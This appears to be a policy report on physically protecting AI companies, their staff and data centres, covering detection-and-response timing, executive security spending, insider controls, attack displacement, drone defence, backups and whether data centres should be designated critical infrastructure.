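Physical protection has four parts. A visible guard or camera may deter an attacker from trying. If he does try, sensors or staff have to detect him, barriers have to delay him, and guards or police have to respond before he finishes.

Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that people decided against. The other three parts depend on timing. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), an American military standard for electronic security systems, gives the basic principle: guards must respond to a detected intrusion in less time than the intruder needs to do damage. An attack is therefore stopped only if:

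Delay remaining after detection > response time

Suppose the guards at a data centre need four minutes to reach the computer hall. If a sensor on the fence detects an intruder six minutes before he can get in and damage the machines, the guards arrive with two minutes to spare. With the same guards and barriers but the first sensor on the building's door, he is detected only three minutes before he can do damage, and the guards arrive a minute too late.

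The developer could solve the problem by putting a sensor on the fence, adding an inner door that takes more than a minute to break through, or stationing the guards closer. A taller fence would not help if nothing detects the intruder until he reaches the door, because the guards wouldn't know he was climbing it.

In the military standard's example, an intruder typically needs 8 to 10 seconds to climb a fence, one or two minutes to get through an outside door, window or wall, two to four minutes to get through a hardened inner door, and three minutes to do his work inside. Including the time to cross open ground, the total is 8 minutes 39 seconds. The fence provides almost none of that delay, so it is useful mainly as a place to put sensors. If a motion sensor in the last room gives the first alarm, the guards have only three minutes to respond.

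Response time also includes the time it takes to check the alarm. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), an American government research centre, lists this as a separate step, in which an operator looks at the video and decides whether there is a threat. In the invented example, an operator used to false alarms from foxes might take two and a half minutes. The guards would then arrive after six and a half minutes, too late even with the sensor on the fence.

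*PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, describes another principle, "balanced delay", which means that every route to the target should take an intruder about the same time. Building a wall that takes ten minutes to break through wastes money if an intruder can get through the loading door beside it in one minute.

### Protecting people

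The timing rule helps explain the two halves of the attack of 10 April 2026. Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home from outside. Throwing a bomb takes seconds, so no guard could have arrived in time to stop him, and it was the gate that caught fire. At OpenAI's headquarters, he needed time to get in. He allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair, and the police arrested him while he still had incendiary devices. But if he had set fire to the doors as soon as he arrived, the guards might have been too late there too.

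Distance, solid barriers and fire-resistant materials therefore probably protect a house near a street better than a fast response does. A guard can still put out a fire or get a family to safety.

#### What companies spend on executives

Spending on executive protection has grown quickly. In 2025, 38.1 per cent of the technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed such spending, up from 26.8 per cent in 2021. The figures come from Equilar, which analysed company filings for The Wall Street Journal. Three companies close to the AI boom reported large increases:

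| Company | Spending in 2025 | Increase over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Nearly $3 million | 150% |
| Oracle | $5.6 million | 85.5% |
| Salesforce | About $4 million | About $1 million |

Most of Oracle's money paid for security at the home of its co-founder, Larry Ellison. The company cited "specific threats and safety concerns".

These figures reflect how worried companies are and don't measure how safe their executives are. AI is also not the only reason for the increase, because the murder of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024 gave every large company a reason to spend more. A simple comparison of guarded and unguarded executives wouldn't tell researchers much about whether guards work. Companies guard the people who receive the most threats, so guarded executives might be attacked more often even if the guards are effective.

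#### Doors, logos and addresses

Controlling who enters an office is cheaper than guarding a home. The man who got into Anthropic's lobby in April followed an employee through a badge-access door. A gate that admits one person per badge would probably have stopped him sooner, though staff would have to queue each morning. AI companies have published no figures on how often such gates keep intruders out.

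Companies can also give attackers less information. According to a security professional who spoke to the Journal, AI companies increasingly discourage ordinary staff from wearing company logos, especially in unfamiliar areas. Companies could also help staff remove their home addresses from public websites. This might make it harder for some attackers to prepare, since Moreno-Gama allegedly carried a list of addresses, but it won't help if someone has already copied the information. There is no good evidence on how much either precaution helps.

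After the attack, Altman instead posted a photograph of his husband and baby, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker. No one can tell whether it has.

### Protecting sites

Data-centre operators are buying more security. Bloomberg Government reports that some sites have biometric checkpoints and robot guard dogs. No published study shows whether robot dogs prevent intrusions. Bloomberg Government also reports that some operators are building their own substations. These can sit behind the operator's fence and sensors, which would make an attack like the one in Mesa harder, but the power lines that supply them still run through open country.

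*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military handbook, recommends placing the most important equipment near the centre of a building, behind several barriers. This is much cheaper at the design stage than later.

#### Location

Location matters most in a war. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026), Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business, estimates that about 80 per cent of Russia's data centres are in or around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that sites inside large countries such as the United States have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks.

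That protection doesn't apply to attackers who already live there. A remote site may have fewer angry neighbours, but the police take longer to reach it, so the operator needs stronger doors or more guards. Operators also can't choose sites freely, because a data centre needs a lot of electricity, cooling and fast network connections.

#### Drone defence

Russia's digital ministry responded to the October strikes by recommending anti-drone nets, signal jammers, camouflage and underground sites, among other measures. TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026) quotes a Russian investment director who puts shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections at 5 to 10 per cent of a site's cost. He compares this with losing 87 per cent of the site's cost in a strike.

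His comparison leaves out the likelihood of a strike. If the protection always worked, it would pay for itself when the chance of a strike over the site's lifetime exceeded:

- 0.05 ÷ 0.87 = about 6 per cent, at the lower cost
- 0.10 ÷ 0.87 = about 11 per cent, at the higher cost

If nets and jammers worked only half the time, the chance of an attack would have to be twice as high to justify their cost. Including the cost of downtime would lower these thresholds. The risk to a data centre near Moscow may well exceed them, but the risk to one in Ohio almost certainly doesn't. There is no good evidence yet on how often nets and jammers save a data centre.

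An American operator can detect drones but generally can't bring them down, because only certain government agencies may intercept them, according to Forbes.

#### Copies in other regions

Backup copies have the strongest record of any protection for a site. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that after the Gulf strikes, Amazon said most customers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. Customers who kept data only at the worst-damaged sites could not recover it. Yandex's customers had a similar experience, so the Gulf result was probably not a fluke.

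Ukraine has gone further by running many of its services on Amazon's cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* argues that this makes these services more resilient than Russia's, because engineers can quickly move them to another country. The Atlantic Council (2026) notes, however, that they now depend entirely on network links, which an enemy can also attack.

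Spare computing capacity is expensive, unlike spare copies of files. According to the American Security Project, a fully fault-tolerant data centre duplicates its power, cooling and AI hardware, so a developer that wanted this for a training cluster would have to buy nearly everything twice. Even a company with spare capacity may not know whether switching to it will work. Bloomberg Government reports that companies have had few real opportunities to practise switching.

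### Restricting insiders

Fences and doors do little to stop an employee with a badge. A developer can try to avoid hiring dangerous people, limit what each employee can access, and watch for misuse.

Background checks can reveal a false identity or a criminal record, but they are much less useful against someone who has done nothing wrong yet. Edward Snowden, for example, passed the US government's vetting for access to secrets before he leaked them. One case doesn't show how many people vetting has kept out, and AI companies publish no results that would help. The American Security Project reports that in January 2026 the body that sets reliability standards for the North American electricity grid rated insiders as the greatest of the threats it assessed.

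With divided access, no one person can carry out a dangerous action alone. For example, a company might require two employees to approve every copy of its model weights. If one employee in 500 would steal the weights and the company pairs people at random, the chance that both members of a pair are thieves is:

1/500 × 1/500 = 1 in 250,000

Requiring a second person to approve copying would protect less in practice than in theory, because a thief might choose a friend as the approver or trick an honest colleague, and a foreign intelligence service might recruit both people. The company also has to pay for the second person's time, including at night when something breaks. No AI company has published evidence of how many thefts the rule has prevented.

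The case of the OpenAI engineer shows why a company needs more than one measure. He allegedly entered a conference room without permission despite access controls, but staff found the recorder while it was still there, and cameras had filmed him nearby. Staff would have no device to find if an employee memorised a conversation instead of recording it.

### Do attackers move to other targets?

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from airports. Hijackings fell sharply after American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined what happened to other kinds of attack, using quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical method tracks how several kinds of attack rise and fall together, and whether their levels shift after a new policy.

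Researchers found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations, kidnappings and sieges in which attackers held hostages inside a building. Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups, like businesses, have limited resources, so when one kind of attack requires more of them, the groups turn to similar kinds.

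Other research supports the finding that hijackings fell more firmly than the finding that attackers switched to other methods. *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks*, from START, an American research centre on terrorism, describes a database of 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003. *Testing a rational choice model* found that new attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made hijackers more likely to be caught. START concluded that such measures did not work against other kinds of attack. The Canadian summary says only that displacement "may" have occurred.

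Protection can be useful even when it displaces some attacks. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared metal detectors with better security for American embassies, tougher laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya, and judged the detectors the most successful. The fall in incidents involving diplomats also shows that protecting one place can sometimes reduce attacks elsewhere.

#### From headquarters to homes

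Guards at a headquarters could make things worse if attackers go to people's homes instead. Suppose an attack on the lobby would injure 0.1 people on average, and an attack on a home would injure 0.4. If guards deter ten attackers from the lobby, they prevent one expected injury. If three of the ten then attack homes, they cause 1.2, so the guards have increased the harm. The two effects cancel out when a quarter of the deterred attackers switch:

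0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 25 per cent

Nobody knows the true share for AI companies. The attackers in Enders and Sandler's data often belonged to organised groups that could plan several kinds of attack, while many of the people who have threatened AI companies acted alone and had one grievance. Some of these people would probably give up if their first plan were blocked. But the Secret Service found that attackers of public figures sometimes changed targets when their first choice seemed too hard to reach, so lone attackers can switch too.

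The recent cases don't settle whether protecting one target shifts attacks to another. Moreno-Gama allegedly attacked Altman's home first and then went to the headquarters, so the guards there did not deter him. The advice about logos suggests that companies expect danger to ordinary staff, but it doesn't suggest that better protection for executives caused that danger.

Even without knowing the exact share, a developer can reduce this risk by extending some protection to the people an attacker might choose next. Anthropic's security team has expanded its protection from the chief executive to other founders, senior executives and their families, according to an online post by a current or former member of the team. Junior staff could at least get a number to call about threats and help removing their addresses from public view. Local officials don't work for the developer, so someone else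 may have to protect them.

### Who should pay, and who should protect?

A guard post staffed day and night takes 8,760 hours of work a year, which costs $438,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. Oracle's budget for executive protection would pay for about 13 such posts. A city with 25 councillors would need about $11 million a year to put one at each of their homes, which few cities could afford.

There is a good case for developers to pay for most of their own protection, since they profit from the sites and know them best. But they may spend too little if they count only their own losses. If an attacker blows up a substation that supplies a developer's site, for example, a hospital on the same line can also lose power. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* also notes that "tech companies are still just companies", and an individual company can't defend itself against an army.

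Customers may also have to pay. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations research institute UNIDIR, warns that handling military and civilian work in the same data centre puts civilian services at greater risk. Scroll.in's *Are data embassies the future in era of conflicts* quotes an expert who says businesses then have to pay heavily for war-risk insurance and for recovery sites in several regions. Customers can ask whether a military uses the same building, but data-centre space is so scarce that operators can refuse to answer.

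#### Two sets of proposals

Connor Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations mainly concerns wars. Mint's *Decoded* (2026), which summarises the analysis, puts recovery ahead of protection. It proposes that companies keep backups and spread their work across sites, and that governments consider whether rules that keep data inside a country make recovery harder. The evidence from Amazon and Yandex supports this approach, which helps less with large training clusters, because developers can't split them among small sites, and does not protect staff.

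The American Security Project wants the federal government to do more, and proposes minimum standards for physical and computer security, incident reporting at the largest sites, and joint exercises with the agencies responsible for water and power. It estimates that the country will need an extra $2 billion for defences by 2030, alongside $500 billion for computing. The defences would add only 0.4 per cent to the spending on computing, but the $2 billion is a rough figure, for which the organisation cites a commercial guide to construction costs.

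Mandatory reporting may be the most useful of these ideas, because it would start to show how often intruders get in and which measures stop them.

#### Should data centres be critical infrastructure?

The United States recognises 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, whose failure would seriously harm the country. Each has a federal agency that helps owners assess risks and respond to incidents. Data centres have no sector of their own. The American Security Project proposes making AI data centres a seventeenth sector, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

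On 29 April 2026, a US House subcommittee discussed whether to recognise data centres as a separate critical infrastructure sector. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that the present system doesn't make clear which agency should lead the response to an attack, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. Witnesses from the telecoms and space industries supported separate recognition, which Britain has already given data centres. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, suggested one sector for data centres and cloud companies. A fourth witness, Scott Algeier, took no position but said data centres were already part of the discussions on critical infrastructure.

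Algeier's point weakens the case for a new sector. The American Security Project writes that no federal agency is responsible for data centres, but Montgomery (2026) explains in his written testimony that they fall partly under the communications sector and partly under the information technology sector, both of which CISA oversees. The problem is therefore more that responsibility is unclear than that it is missing. A new sector could clarify it, but CISA might also do so by explaining how it divides the work, which Montgomery asks Congress to require.

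CISA also lacks staff. Montgomery reports that 40 per cent of posts in its key areas are vacant and that the president's 2027 budget proposes to cut its funding by $707 million. CISA's latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015. The dispute over the budget matters more than the one over the label, because giving CISA responsibility for another sector without more money would change little in practice.

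### The cost to openness and protest

Some protective measures harm people who threaten nobody. If a council moves a planning meeting online after a threat, residents lose the chance to confront the people deciding on a project. A company that closes the pavement outside its office removes the place where it would notice peaceful protesters.

The label "critical infrastructure" could add to these costs if lawmakers used it to justify heavier penalties for trespassing near a data centre. Some of the language in the debate is already careless. The American Security Project writes that "Protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives" at equipment such as generators, which might lead readers to conclude that protesters in general use explosives. However, the man accused of the Mesa explosion has no reported motive, and Extinction Rebellion's balloons in Amsterdam were not explosives.

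Developers and local councils can limit the harm that security measures do to protest and public debate by restricting particular acts and places. A guard can stop anyone who climbs the fence without removing people who hold placards, and a council can check bags at the door of a public meeting and still let everyone speak. These checks take time and money, and they may keep some residents away.

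Secrecy needs similar limits. The guards' schedule would help an attacker, so a developer has reason to keep it secret. Withholding a site's water use on security grounds, when publishing it would not help an attacker, gives residents another reason to distrust the developer.

### Would reducing grievances prevent violence?

Governments can also make peaceful action more worthwhile. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), a review of economic research, lists policies that make non-violent acts easier alongside those that make attacks harder or destroy terrorists' resources. For data centres, this could mean early public consultation, lower electricity bills or money for local services.

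American politicians have proposed several such measures. Suhas Subramanyam, a congressman from northern Virginia, introduced four bills on data centres in September 2026. One would require states to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, and another would set out good practice on where to build, according to MeriTalk's *Subramanyam Calls for Community-first Approach to Data Centers*. He also criticised secret agreements between developers and local governments. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* that Greg Landsman, a congressman from Ohio, wants to ban such agreements.

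Making data centres pay has broad support. The House passed a bill on this by 417 votes to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats blocked the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

#### The evidence on violence

No study has tested whether consultation or local benefits reduce violence against AI companies or the officials who approve data centres. The closest evidence is the survey that linked anger to support for undemocratic practices among Americans who felt ignored. Its findings make it plausible that listening to residents would help, but it measured only attitudes and did not track attacks.

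The shooting in Indianapolis is a reason for caution about relying on consultation, since the project there had gone through a city commission. People can still feel ignored after a formal process, and whoever fired the shots may have wanted to stop the project rather than to be heard. Better consultation would also do nothing to deter someone who attacks because they believe AI will kill everyone, or because they want a refund.

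Concessions could encourage violence if people believe threats led to them. A developer can reduce this risk by offering consultation and benefits at the start of every project, before anyone makes a threat, and by giving nothing extra in response to one.

The November 2026 elections may provide some evidence on whether lawful success calms potential attackers. According to Reuters' *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*, public anger over data centres and electricity costs helped the Democrats win control of both houses of Congress. If that win calms potential attackers, threats should fall, at least among people whose main complaint is data centres. Researchers would have to count threats separately from lawful opposition, because a resident who stops signing petitions was probably never going to attack anyone.

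A better test would compare similar towns with proposed data centres. Some would get early consultation and a guaranteed share of the tax revenue, and the others would follow the usual process. Attacks are too rare to show a difference, but police reports of threats against officials might be common enough. Consultation and fair bills would be worthwhile even if they didn't reduce threats, so a town need not wait for the result.
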